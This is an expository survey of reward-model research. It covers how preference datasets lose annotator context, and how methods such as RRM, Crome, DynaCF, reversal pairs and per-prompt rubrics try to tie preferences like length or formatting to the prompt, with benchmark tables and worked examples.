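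| Information recorded | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for a type of task | The user the annotator imagined |
| The annotator's background | What they needed in this conversation |
| Strength of the preference | Why it was strong |
| Ratings for separate qualities | How much each quality counted for this prompt |
| A written reason | Where the reason stops applying |

HelpSteer3-Preference has different guidelines for different tasks. Annotators of code check whether it has enough comments and follows established style, and annotators of multilingual conversations penalize replies in the wrong language. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attaches information to individual pairs: the task category, how objective and how controversial the question is, the desired qualities, and a guideline for judging it. Language models receive this information in their instructions when they label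 further pairs.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 participants answered a survey about their background, values and wishes for AI, then talked with language models about topics of their own choosing and rated the responses. They were given no guidelines about what makes a response good, because PRISM's creators wanted to capture differences between people. People who raised the same subject still preferred different responses. One cluster of prompts was about whether God exists, and the participants who wrote them included seven who were religious and seven who were not. A profile like PRISM's can supply information missing from such a prompt, including the person's country of residence. That would have mattered for the US hotline number that some of OpenAI's annotators favoured.

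*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, which makes it easier to tell a divided population from a careless annotator. Annotators also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

A profile is useful only if the responses differ in ways that matter to the person. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want religious comfort or a secular reply, but we can't learn which from their choice if every response is secular. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

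In PRISM and part of Community Alignment, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the responses, so their choices reflect what the user wanted. Outside annotators may misjudge this. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared people's labels for the emotions in their own posts with labels from outsiders, and found agreement between 0 and 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. This is only an analogy, because choosing a useful response is a different task from reading emotions.

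HelpSteer2-Preference directly compares how some of these records affect training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used the same prompts and responses throughout and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choice only, scalar model | 91.5% |
| Choice, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Ratings for helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Ratings for five qualities | 92.4% |
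| Choice only, model that compares both responses in text | 90.0% |
| The same model, trained to write the annotator's reason first | 88.1% |

Weighting by strength multiplies a pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3. In the Pell Grant example, this could correct the ranking. If the 60% mark A "slightly better" and the 40% mark B "much better", the weighted totals are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B. But the project's cleaning step can undo this benefit. If three of five annotators mark A slightly better and two mark B much better, the step keeps the three closest judgments, which all favour A, and removes those of the two people with the most at stake.

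The written reasons didn't help, but the experiment didn't test whether recorded context would. The model learned to produce reasons but didn't receive any as input, and the dataset had fewer than 7,000 pairs. RewardBench also doesn't measure whether a model applies a preference only in the context it was given in.

### What the datasets encode

In 2026, Movva, Milli and colleagues published *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a study of seven preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network to describe the difference between two responses using about four features from a list of 32. A language model then named the features, and the researchers measured how each one affected a response's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

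Some features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on Arena, while HH-RLHF annotators favoured responses that deflected unethical requests. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so the setting may not be the only cause. But developers often merge datasets, and if they don't record which one each pair came from, the source becomes a hidden context. A source label would help explain the conflict, though reward models can also memorize quirks of a dataset, and no such label exists for new users.

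In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model might learn that mentioning sustainability is bad even when it is relevant, as in a question about reducing a household's emissions. They raise this risk but don't test whether it happens.

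Adding the prompt to the text that the method analysed did not improve its predictions, but annotators' preferences may still have depended on the prompt. Responses often reveal what the user asked for, so the prompt may have added little new information. The method also subtracts one response's numerical representation from the other's, which would cancel much of what the shared prompt contributes to both.

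Movva and colleagues also measured how much knowing who made a choice helps predict it. Community Alignment's annotators disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each annotator's taste for this one feature from up to 16 conversations improved a standard measure of prediction by at most 1.1%. Recording other facts might improve it more.

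In a separate test, reversing 1,000 Arena labels that had favoured unsafe answers over refusals raised a reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%. The reversal replaced the users' preferences with a developer's standard and didn't recover any context behind the original choices.

### Cost, privacy and invented reasons

The cost of recording context depends on how often annotators have to provide it. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes, or roughly £2 per conversation. Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour. At those rates, if each reason took 30 seconds to write, reasons for all of Community Alignment's comparisons would cost about $54,000 to $175,000 in wages. A five-minute profile of every annotator would cost about $8,000 to $27,000. Profiles are cheaper because each annotator fills out only one for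 all their choices, but a single profile can't record what the annotator wanted in a particular conversation.

Profiles also create a privacy risk. PRISM replaces names with codes, checks for identifying details and forbids users of the data from identifying participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that risks remain, since participants discussed sensitive subjects and the data link those conversations to facts such as religion and country. A project could often record what an annotator needs from a response without recording personal details. For example, "wants an explanation without technical terms" may be as useful for judging a comparison as the person's age, education and occupation.

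A harder objection is that people may invent reasons after they have chosen. An annotator might pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, then write that it was more accurate. PRISM participants rated how well their favourite response did on various qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. The two ratings were strongly correlated for every quality except safety. Participants may have chosen for those reasons, or they may have decided afterwards that whatever the response did well had influenced them.

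Movva and colleagues provide some evidence that written reasons are informative. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of explanations matched at least one feature their method found in that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that were absent. The explanations therefore refer to real differences between the responses. But invented reasons probably would too, because an annotator looking for a justification would pick a visible difference.

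The problem is worse when a language model supplies the reason afterwards. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), GPT-4o is given the winning response and infers the qualities that probably decided the comparison. An experiment by Pitis and colleagues suggests how misleading such inferences could be. They had GPT-4 guess the context of comparisons from Chatbot Arena and gave the guesses to existing reward models. UltraRM's agreement with users rose from 77.1% to 78.7% when GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and responses alone, and to 85.8% when it was also given the user's choice. Guesses made with the user's choice may have captured more of what the user wanted, but they could also have revealed that choice to the reward model.

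Asking annotators what they value before they choose a response keeps the choice from influencing their answer, but a general question may not be specific enough. PRISM's survey asked participants what they valued before they talked to any model, and their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. Annotators could instead describe the user they imagine for a particular prompt before seeing either response. That description would be specific, and the choice still couldn't influence it.

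## Can training data be built so that a preference stays tied to its context?

An annotator's note about the imagined user helps only if training makes the reward model use it. The same is true of the context already in ordinary prompts, such as whether the user asks "How do vaccines work?" or "What is the boiling point of water?" Several groups have tried to make reward models rely more on the prompt by adding pairs to the data, rewriting responses, or weighting pairs differently.

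Changing the training data in this way can weaken a reward model's preference for length on every prompt, or remove it for quick facts while keeping it for explanations. Weakening it everywhere helps when a user asks for the boiling point of water, but may hurt when a user wants a full explanation. Most of the researchers aimed to weaken it everywhere because they regard length and formatting as artifacts.

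### Pairing a prompt with other prompts' responses

Liu and colleagues proved that ordinary training can't always distinguish a good fit to the prompt from an artifact. They also proposed a remedy called RRM (robust reward model). They shuffle the dataset so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four written for two other prompts. If both responses in a pair were written for the prompt, the pair keeps its original label. A response written for the prompt beats one that wasn't, and two responses written for other prompts tie. For the vaccine prompt, the short answer that originally lost now beats a long pancake recipe, and the recipe ties with a one-line answer about boiling water.

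Six responses make 15 pairs, so each original pair yields 14 new ones. Eight of these have a winner and six are ties. The researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, which implies that the ordinary model was off by that much on about a third of the pairs it scored.

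They trained both versions from Gemma 2 9B to read two responses together and predict the winner. The table gives each version's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

RRM may not always lower reasoning accuracy. When Mao and colleagues applied it to a scalar reward model built on Llama 3 8B, reasoning accuracy rose from 78% to 82%.

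Policies trained with RRM's labels wrote answers 29% shorter. Their win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, but their length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the ties lowered the length-controlled win rate only slightly, to 51.7%.

Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of the chosen responses. In best-of-N sampling, the ordinary reward model picked responses with this opening more often than the RRM version did.

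However, a reward model can satisfy all the new labels and still favour longer responses when both are on-topic. Suppose it gives every off-topic response 0 points, a short on-topic response 5 and a long on-topic response 7. On-topic responses always beat off-topic ones, and off-topic responses always tie, as the new labels require. But the rambling answer about boiling water beats "100 °C at sea level" by 7 to 5. The ties rule out a length bonus for all responses, but allow one for relevant responses only. This bonus counts as a contextual signal in the RRM framework because applying it requires reading the prompt, but it doesn't depend on what the user wants.

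Reward models can already recognize off-topic responses. In RMGAP, they were weak at choosing among on-topic responses in different styles, and RRM adds no pairs of on-topic responses that differ in style.

The labelling rule also assumes that the rejected response is acceptable, since it ranks that response above every off-topic one. For a dangerous request, the rejected response may contain harmful instructions, and the off-topic response may be a refusal from another conversation. The rule then marks the harmful instructions as better. Safety accuracy still rose by 5 points, so such pairs were probably too rare to do much damage.

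### Rewriting one quality at a time

A rewrite can isolate a single quality better than an off-topic response can, since an off-topic response differs from an on-topic one in many ways. In the earlier example where length had weight *a* and accuracy had weight *b*, the vaccine pair determined only the sum *a* + *b*. If a language model rewrites the long answer to make one claim false but keeps the length the same, the reward gap between the two versions depends only on *b*.

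*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method based on such rewrites. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then improves a weak answer on one of these qualities or worsens a strong answer on one. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version is the chosen response.

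Rewrites often change other things too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore shows the same two answers again with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The loss for a tie is

tie loss = −½ [log sigmoid(gap) + log sigmoid(−gap)].

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when either answer leads by 2 points. A reward model that favours the clearer answer only because it is longer will still favour it when the question is unrelated, and so will incur a higher penalty.

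The researchers compared Crome with ordinary training and RRM, using scalar reward models built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Crome had the best average score, mainly because of its results on safety, while RRM scored higher on hard chat. In a version that compares responses directly, Crome also beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench. This benchmark alters RewardBench examples in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

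There is a good argument for removing length as a factor if the reward model learns to reward the right qualities instead. People may prefer long explanations because they are more complete. A reward model that rewards completeness would then score the longer vaccine answer higher without rewarding length itself, and would give no credit for the history of the Celsius scale. But the value of completeness also depends on context, since a user in a hurry may want only the main point.

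Crome could tie a preference to its context if the language model listed completeness as an attribute for one question and brevity for another. The paper's causal model instead treats length as a feature that never determines quality. Srivastava and colleagues prove that rewrites let a reward model recover the true effect of each attribute even with many artifacts. But their proof assumes that overall quality is a fixed function of the listed attributes, so it doesn't cover an attribute whose importance changes with the prompt.

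Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewrites to add an unwanted feature, such as jargon, rather than change a wanted one. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen response to this new version. If the model scores the chosen response *q* higher in other respects and gives jargon a bonus of *j*, the chosen response leads by *q* − *j*. Training increases this lead, partly by reducing *j*.

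This lowered average miscalibration, the rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. The method could not preserve a justified preference, because each feature appeared only in losing responses in the extra training data. A jargon-filled answer lost even if the person asking was a specialist, and a list lost even if the prompt asked for step-by-step instructions.

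### Choosing which pairs to learn from

A developer can also keep the original responses and labels but change which pairs the reward model learns from. Mao and colleagues choose the pairs using the prompt-free part of each reward gap, which is the number *d* that makes the weighted average of sigmoid(gap − *d*) across prompts equal one half.

Suppose the long vaccine answer leads the short one by 3 points with their own prompt and by 2 with a second prompt, but trails by 1 with a third, and the prompts' weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A binary search for *d* starts with a range that must contain it, say −8 to 8, and tries the midpoint, 0. The average there is 0.80, so *d* must be higher. At *d* = 4 the average is 0.19, so *d* must be lower. The search then tries 2, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and approaches 2.26. Subtracting 2.26 from the original 3-point lead leaves 0.74 as the prompt-related part.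 The reward model scores the responses once with each prompt, and the search reuses those scores.

A plain average would be simpler, but a few extreme scores could dominate it. In an example from Mao and colleagues, one response leads by a million points on 0.1% of prompts and trails by one point on the rest. Its average lead is about 1,000 points, although it is worse on 99.9% of prompts.

During training, the method computes *d* for each pair in a batch, always as chosen minus rejected. It then splits the pairs into low and high groups at a boundary that is smoothed over successive batches. The reward model trains on the low group, and the high group returns to the pool, where each pair can be reconsidered a limited number of times. When *d* is high, the model already favours the chosen response for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and more training on that pair would mostly strengthen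 its reliance on those reasons.

Mao and colleagues tested this on their length-biased dataset, in which the longer response won 80% of the pairs. Once the reward model starts to favour length, *d* becomes low for pairs that the shorter response won, so the method selects them more often. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 55.8%, compared with 50.6% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. The gain over ordinary training is several times the variation between runs. However, accuracy on hard chat rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, so the reward model must still have relied on some misleading preference there.

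Selecting pairs this way does not necessarily remove length as a factor. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the longer response wins 90% of the time for explanations and 20% for quick facts. A developer could give less weight to every pair that the longer response won, until longer and shorter responses win equally often overall. The last column shows how much a rule that uses context reduces the loss compared with the best length-only rule.

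| Share of quick facts | Weighting | Longer wins, explanations | Longer wins, quick facts | Gain from using context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | As collected | 90% | 20% | 0.191 |
| 20% | Balanced | 74% | 7% | 0.232 |
| 2% | As collected | 90% | 20% | 0.026 |
| 2% | Balanced | 54% | 3% | 0.043 |

After balancing, a length-only rule does no better than guessing, so using the context improves the reward model's accuracy more. Balancing can therefore help the model learn that the preference depends on context. But it also weakens the justified preference for long explanations, and almost eliminates it when quick facts are rare. A similar loss may explain why accuracy fell by 8 to 9 points when Singhal and colleagues balanced two of their datasets.

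Mao and colleagues also tried their method on ordinary preference data. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model | Training data | Ordinary | RRM | Selection by prompt-free reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 300,000 mixed pairs | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 300,000 mixed pairs | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | SHP | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | SHP | 55% | 58% | 64% |

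They chose the best-performing settings for their own method, but this explains little of the gain. With Llama on SHP, all four settings they tried scored between 70% and 72%.

The method's weak point is its estimate of *d*. For most datasets, the researchers can't calculate how likely each prompt was to produce the two responses, so they give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest among other prompts from the dataset, most of which are unrelated. A clear, accurate answer might beat a confused one with nearly any prompt, so the method could treat a sound general preference as a bias. It also can't determine whether a preference for length is right for a particular prompt.

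Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure a reward model's reliance on style more directly. Before training, fixed rules strip surface features such as formatting and wordiness from the chosen response while trying to preserve its content. During training, the reward model scores both versions, and the method gives each pair a weight:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity).

Sensitivity is the average change in the reward gap, plus a penalty if the rejected response moves ahead. If the chosen response leads by 1.5 points with its headers and bold text and by 0.9 without them, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the pair's weight is 0.4. If the chosen response instead falls behind by 0.2 without them, the gap has changed by 1.7 and the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. The edited responses only set the weights, so the reward model never trains on them.

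The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench, where each prompt has a right and a wrong answer in several styles.

| Reward model | Richer style on right answer | Same style | Richer style on wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, weights set once before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
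| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

Weighting the training pairs before training began gave worse results than not weighting them. At that stage, the model hasn't learned which surface features to rely on, so its outputs are a poor guide to which pairs will cause problems. Even when the weights were updated throughout training, the smaller model's accuracy was 41 points lower when the wrong answer had the richer style than when the right one did.

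DynaCF does not check whether the style suited the prompt. If the chosen response is a recipe and the edit turns its numbered steps into a paragraph, a good reward model should score the edited version lower. DynaCF would treat this drop as a sign of a shortcut and reduce the pair's weight, even though the pair is a useful example of when lists help.

It also edits only chosen responses. A plain response that beat a heavily formatted one has little formatting to strip, so its pair will usually keep most of its weight. The effect is therefore probably similar to balancing, with the same benefits and drawbacks.

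### Giving the same pair different winners

A more direct way to teach a condition is to train the reward model on preference reversals. Pitis and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter Mistral RM on about 34,000 examples, including the training portion of RPR. Roughly 10,000 examples came with a criterion, another 10,000 with a scenario, and 13,333 were ordinary UltraFeedback pairs with a generic context such as "Overall quality".

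The researchers randomly chose one criterion and one scenario for each RPR pair. If the two choices were independent, only about half the pairs appeared with each response winning once. Even the pairs that appeared with only one winner gave little support to a rule that ignores context, because each kind of response was about equally likely to win across the dataset.

| Test, with context supplied | Before | After |
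|---|---|---|
| RPR criteria | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| RPR scenarios | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| RewardBench | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless responses) | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| Preference Bench | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, with a guessed criterion | 79.3% | 78.1% |

The RPR test prompts were new to the model, but GPT-4 Turbo had written their contexts and responses in the same way as the training examples. Multifaceted Bench, where the system prompt decides which response wins, provides the most informative result on other data. Training on the RPR mixture raised accuracy there by 10.8 points, nearly two thirds of the 16.8-point gain from training on a mixture that included Multifaceted Bench's own kind of data. The smaller gains on some other tests are less surprising, because context makes little difference to the right answer there.

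A comparison of training sets suggests that the reversals themselves mattered. Pitis and colleagues also trained Mistral RM on 40,000 pairs from the Preference Collection, which supplies a criterion with each pair. In most of these pairs, the same response is better with or without the criterion. Accuracy rose only to 79.8% on RPR scenarios and fell to 64.1% on Multifaceted Bench. Adding a context to every pair may therefore help little if the reward model can pick the better response without using it.

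The improved reward model still performed poorly when the context conflicted with general quality. Under the criterion that favored bad examples, it agreed with Chatbot Arena users 51.8% of the time, down from 64.8% before the extra training. A model that reversed every choice would have agreed with them only about 23% of the time. Both responses in RPR are good, so the training data contained few examples of context overriding a strong general preference.

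RPR also provides little information about length, the only subject of Mao and colleagues' reversed pairs. Adding those pairs lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 52.0% to 46.4%. The largest drop was in reasoning, from 49.0% to 36.5%. The researchers used half of the original data for this test, so that adding a reversed copy of every pair would not increase the amount of training.

The reversed pairs were probably too easy. A reward model could get every one right by matching length to the added instruction, which was always one of two fixed sentences, while the original pairs required judging quality. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to length and failed to learn much of what it could have from the original pairs.

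The part of the reward gaps that doesn't depend on the prompt came to favour the responses that had originally lost. If the model had learned both halves of the data properly, the prompt would have decided the winner. This is better evidence that the model failed to learn the condition than a low RewardBench score, because RewardBench doesn't test whether a model follows instructions about length. The model may have followed those instructions well and learned little else.

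Selecting pairs by prompt-free reward raised the score to 51.6%, almost the same as the score from training on the original pairs alone, mainly because it gave priority to the original pairs, which were harder to learn. For both original and reversed pairs, most of the reward gap now came from the prompt-related part, so the reward model seems to have learned the reversals without losing the original preferences.

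Training on RPR improved the reward model, while training on Mao and colleagues' dataset harmed it, even though both datasets contain reversals. RPR draws its criteria from 40 categories, so no single feature of the responses decides many pairs. Its contexts are varied sentences rather than two fixed ones. Pitis and colleagues also began with a larger model that had already learned general preferences, and included ordinary pairs to preserve them. No experiment has tested these differences separately, but the contrast suggests that reversals work best when the model can't use one simple cue to predict which response is preferred.

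### Benchmarks that reward both outcomes

The designs would affect a preference for length differently, but most of the evidence for them comes from tests that can't detect the difference.

| Design | Likely effect on a preference for length | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic responses (RRM) | Weaker overall, but may persist in any on-topic answer | RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 |
| Unwanted feature added to the loser | Weaker for every prompt | Human judgments of rewrites, RewardBench |
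| One quality changed (Crome) | Weaker, unless the listed qualities include it | RewardBench, reWordBench |
| Pairs selected or reweighted | Weaker overall, but can become conditional | RewardBench, RM-Bench |
| Reversal pairs (RPR) | Untested, though other preferences became conditional | New reversals, Multifaceted Bench |

Suppose one reward model gives 3 points for a correct answer and ignores length. A second model also gives 3 points for a correct answer, but adds 1 point to long explanations and subtracts 1 from long answers to quick factual questions. Each pair in RM-Bench has one right answer and one wrong answer. The second model's adjustment for length changes the 3-point gap between them by at most 1 point, so both models rank every pair correctly and score 100%.

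A reward model that ignores length and one that prefers short answers differ only when both answers are correct. For example, given "100 °C at sea level" and three accurate paragraphs about boiling, the first model scores them equally and the second prefers the short answer. RewardBench pairs therefore can't distinguish the two models when the rejected response contains a clear error.

Some measures even favour removing the preference everywhere. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length across all prompts, so a policy that writes longer answers only when users want them gets little credit for doing so. Likewise, reWordBench tests whether a reward model's scores stay stable under changes that shouldn't matter, but it doesn't test whether they shift when the prompt changes in a way that should matter.

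Crome's results on refusals come closer to testing whether a preference stays tied to its context. Srivastava and colleagues used their reward model for best-of-N sampling on WildGuardTest, which contains both harmful and harmless requests. The selected responses complied with harmful requests less often than those selected using an ordinary reward model or RRM, but refused harmless requests about as often. A reward model that had learned to favour refusals regardless of the request would have led to more refusals of harmless requests too.

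## Does telling the reward model what matters solve the problem?

If the training pairs don't reveal when a preference applies, a developer can give the reward model a written condition along with the prompt and the responses. Suppose a user asks why a second dose of a vaccine helps. A plain answer compares the dose to a reminder that makes the body's protection stronger and longer lasting. A technical answer explains how memory B cells come to produce antibodies that bind more tightly. The criterion "suit a beginner" favours the first answer, and "suit a specialist" favours the second. The criterion tells the reward model which kind of reader the answer is for, but the model still has to apply it, even when it would otherwise score the other answer higher.

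### Training a model to follow a criterion

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter generative reward model that takes a criterion (which they call a principle), a prompt and a list of responses. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks all the responses.

The researchers wrote 200 criteria about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and kept 50 of them for testing. For the training labels, four large language models scored and ranked responses under each criterion. An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking in which each pairwise preference was supported by enough of the models, such as three of the four. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs.

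The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The reward model writes several evaluations of the same list, and each receives a reward, mostly for matching the agreed scores and ranking and partly for correct formatting. Swapping a response that deserves a 5 with one that deserves a 2 lowers the reward more than swapping a 2 with a 1. Training then makes the evaluations with above-average rewards for the group more likely.

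The table gives accuracy on pairs from RABench, the researchers' test with the 50 unused criteria.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Without written reasoning at test time | 73.9% |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 71.3% |
| Trained and tested without criteria | 67.4% |
| Trained by imitation instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

Training the model to imitate correct evaluations made it worse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to memorization. The version without criteria was right about two thirds of the time, even though it never learned what the ranking was supposed to reward. The language models that wrote the responses had all tried to follow the criterion, so the more capable ones probably wrote better responses whatever the criterion was. RABench therefore doesn't isolate preference reversals, unlike the pairs of Pitis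 and colleagues.

On RM-Bench, RewardAnything was given a criterion that put factual correctness above length and presentation. It chose the correct answer 89.4% of the time when that answer had the richer style and 84.4% when the wrong answer did. For a scalar Skywork model, the figures were 89.3% and 52.6%. But style barely affected Qwen3-8B, RewardAnything's starting model, even before the extra training (76.4% and 74.4%). The training made the model more accurate, but its resistance to style may have come from the stated criterion or from the starting model.

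### Writing criteria for each prompt

A single criterion can't cover every request. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, have GPT-5 write a separate *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, for each prompt. GPT-5 sees only the prompt, and it writes the rubric before the policy produces any responses, so every response to that prompt faces the same standard. Another language model then judges whether a response meets each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0):

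rubric score = Σ (weight × judgment) / Σ weights.

Here is how such a rubric could score the two vaccine answers. The weights are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Plain answer | Technical answer | Weight for a beginner | Weight for a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is correct | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Needs no background knowledge | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Explains the mechanism in detail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

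For a beginner, the plain answer scores (3 + 2) / 6 = 0.83 and the technical one (3 + 1) / 6 = 0.67. For a specialist, the scores are reversed. The judgments of the answers are the same for both readers, but the weights differ, and a preference pair doesn't record the weights.

Weng and colleagues combine the rubric score with a language model's overall rating of the response and a score from short programs that check explicit requirements such as a word limit. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge, the rubric alone scored 77.0% on RewardBench 2 and the overall rating alone scored 80.0%. Combining the two raised the score to 84.7%, so the overall rating captured something the written criteria missed. Adding the programs raised it to 85.1%.

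That general judgment can also override the criteria. Suppose the overall rating is 0.9 for the technical answer and 0.6 for the plain one because technical detail looks impressive. For the beginner, the averages are then 0.78 and 0.72, so the wrong answer scores higher. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed formula doesn't resolve severe disagreements between the scores.

The combined reward also worked in reinforcement learning. It raised a seven-billion-parameter policy's average score on two instruction-following tests and one writing test from 40.3 to 49.9. With the same training settings but Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model, the policy reached 44.2. Explicit criteria did better in this comparison, but instruction-following tests suit them particularly well because the requirements for the response are already in the prompt.

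### When the model prefers the other response

A criterion is hardest for a reward model to follow when the model would have chosen differently without it. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Omni-Reward*, using a benchmark of 3,725 pairs of texts, images, videos, audio clips and 3D objects, each pair with a human-written criterion. They first had a model choose without seeing the criterion. They then gave it the criterion and compared its accuracy on pairs where its first choice already satisfied the criterion with its accuracy on pairs where it didn't.

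Accuracy in the second group was 26.32% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that ignored the criterion would be right on every pair in the first group and wrong on every pair in the second, so both models were using it. Part of the difference comes from pairs the models can't judge, rather than from preferences that persist after the criterion is given. If a model can't tell which of two images is sharper, it may choose wrongly both before and after someone asks for the sharper one, which puts the pair in the second group.

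Jin and colleagues also found that ordinary preference training can make a model worse at following criteria. Their starting model judged 61.4% of the text pairs correctly, with a tie as a third possible answer. After training on general preference pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 54.9%. Adding 69,000 pairs with written criteria raised it to 75.3%. The model seems to have learned preferences from the general pairs and applied them even when they conflicted with the stated criterion. Similarly, the scalar models of Pitis and colleagues kept favouring good answers when told to favour bad ones.

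GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. In November 2026, Pan, Xia and colleagues tested much newer models on a related question in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. They gave language-model judges several criteria and told them to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on something, the judge had to answer "underdetermined". The instructions explicitly banned weighting the criteria or counting how many each response won.

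Six open-weight models with no reasoning step received the exact result for each criterion, so they didn't have to read any responses. They judged every clear case correctly but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted. Whenever a model picked the same response in both presentation orders, that response had won more criteria, even though the rule banned choosing this way. Models that reasoned first broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

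The reasoning models did much worse with real responses. On pairs for which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, still named a winner in 16 of 45 presentations, and two open-weight models did so in 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. Some of these verdicts may follow the rule, because a model that reads the responses differently from the raters and finds one better on every criterion should name it the winner. Either way, a model that follows a rule almost perfectly in the abstract can still reach verdicts that the rule's author wouldn't accept.

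### When the criterion is incomplete or wrong

Most rubrics have no rule for conflicts between criteria. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks how to get to campus. One response gives two options with their costs, and the other recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric's four criteria are two options, a mention of cost, a single choice and brevity, so each response meets two of them. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result, and nothing in the rubric favours one set of weights over the other.

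When a rubric leaves a trade-off open, a judge that picks a winner has added a preference of its own. In 400 verified conflicts of this kind, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating its assumption 29.8% of the time. A general preference for detail or brevity can therefore still affect the result wherever the criteria don't settle the trade-off, and the result will look as if it followed from the criteria.

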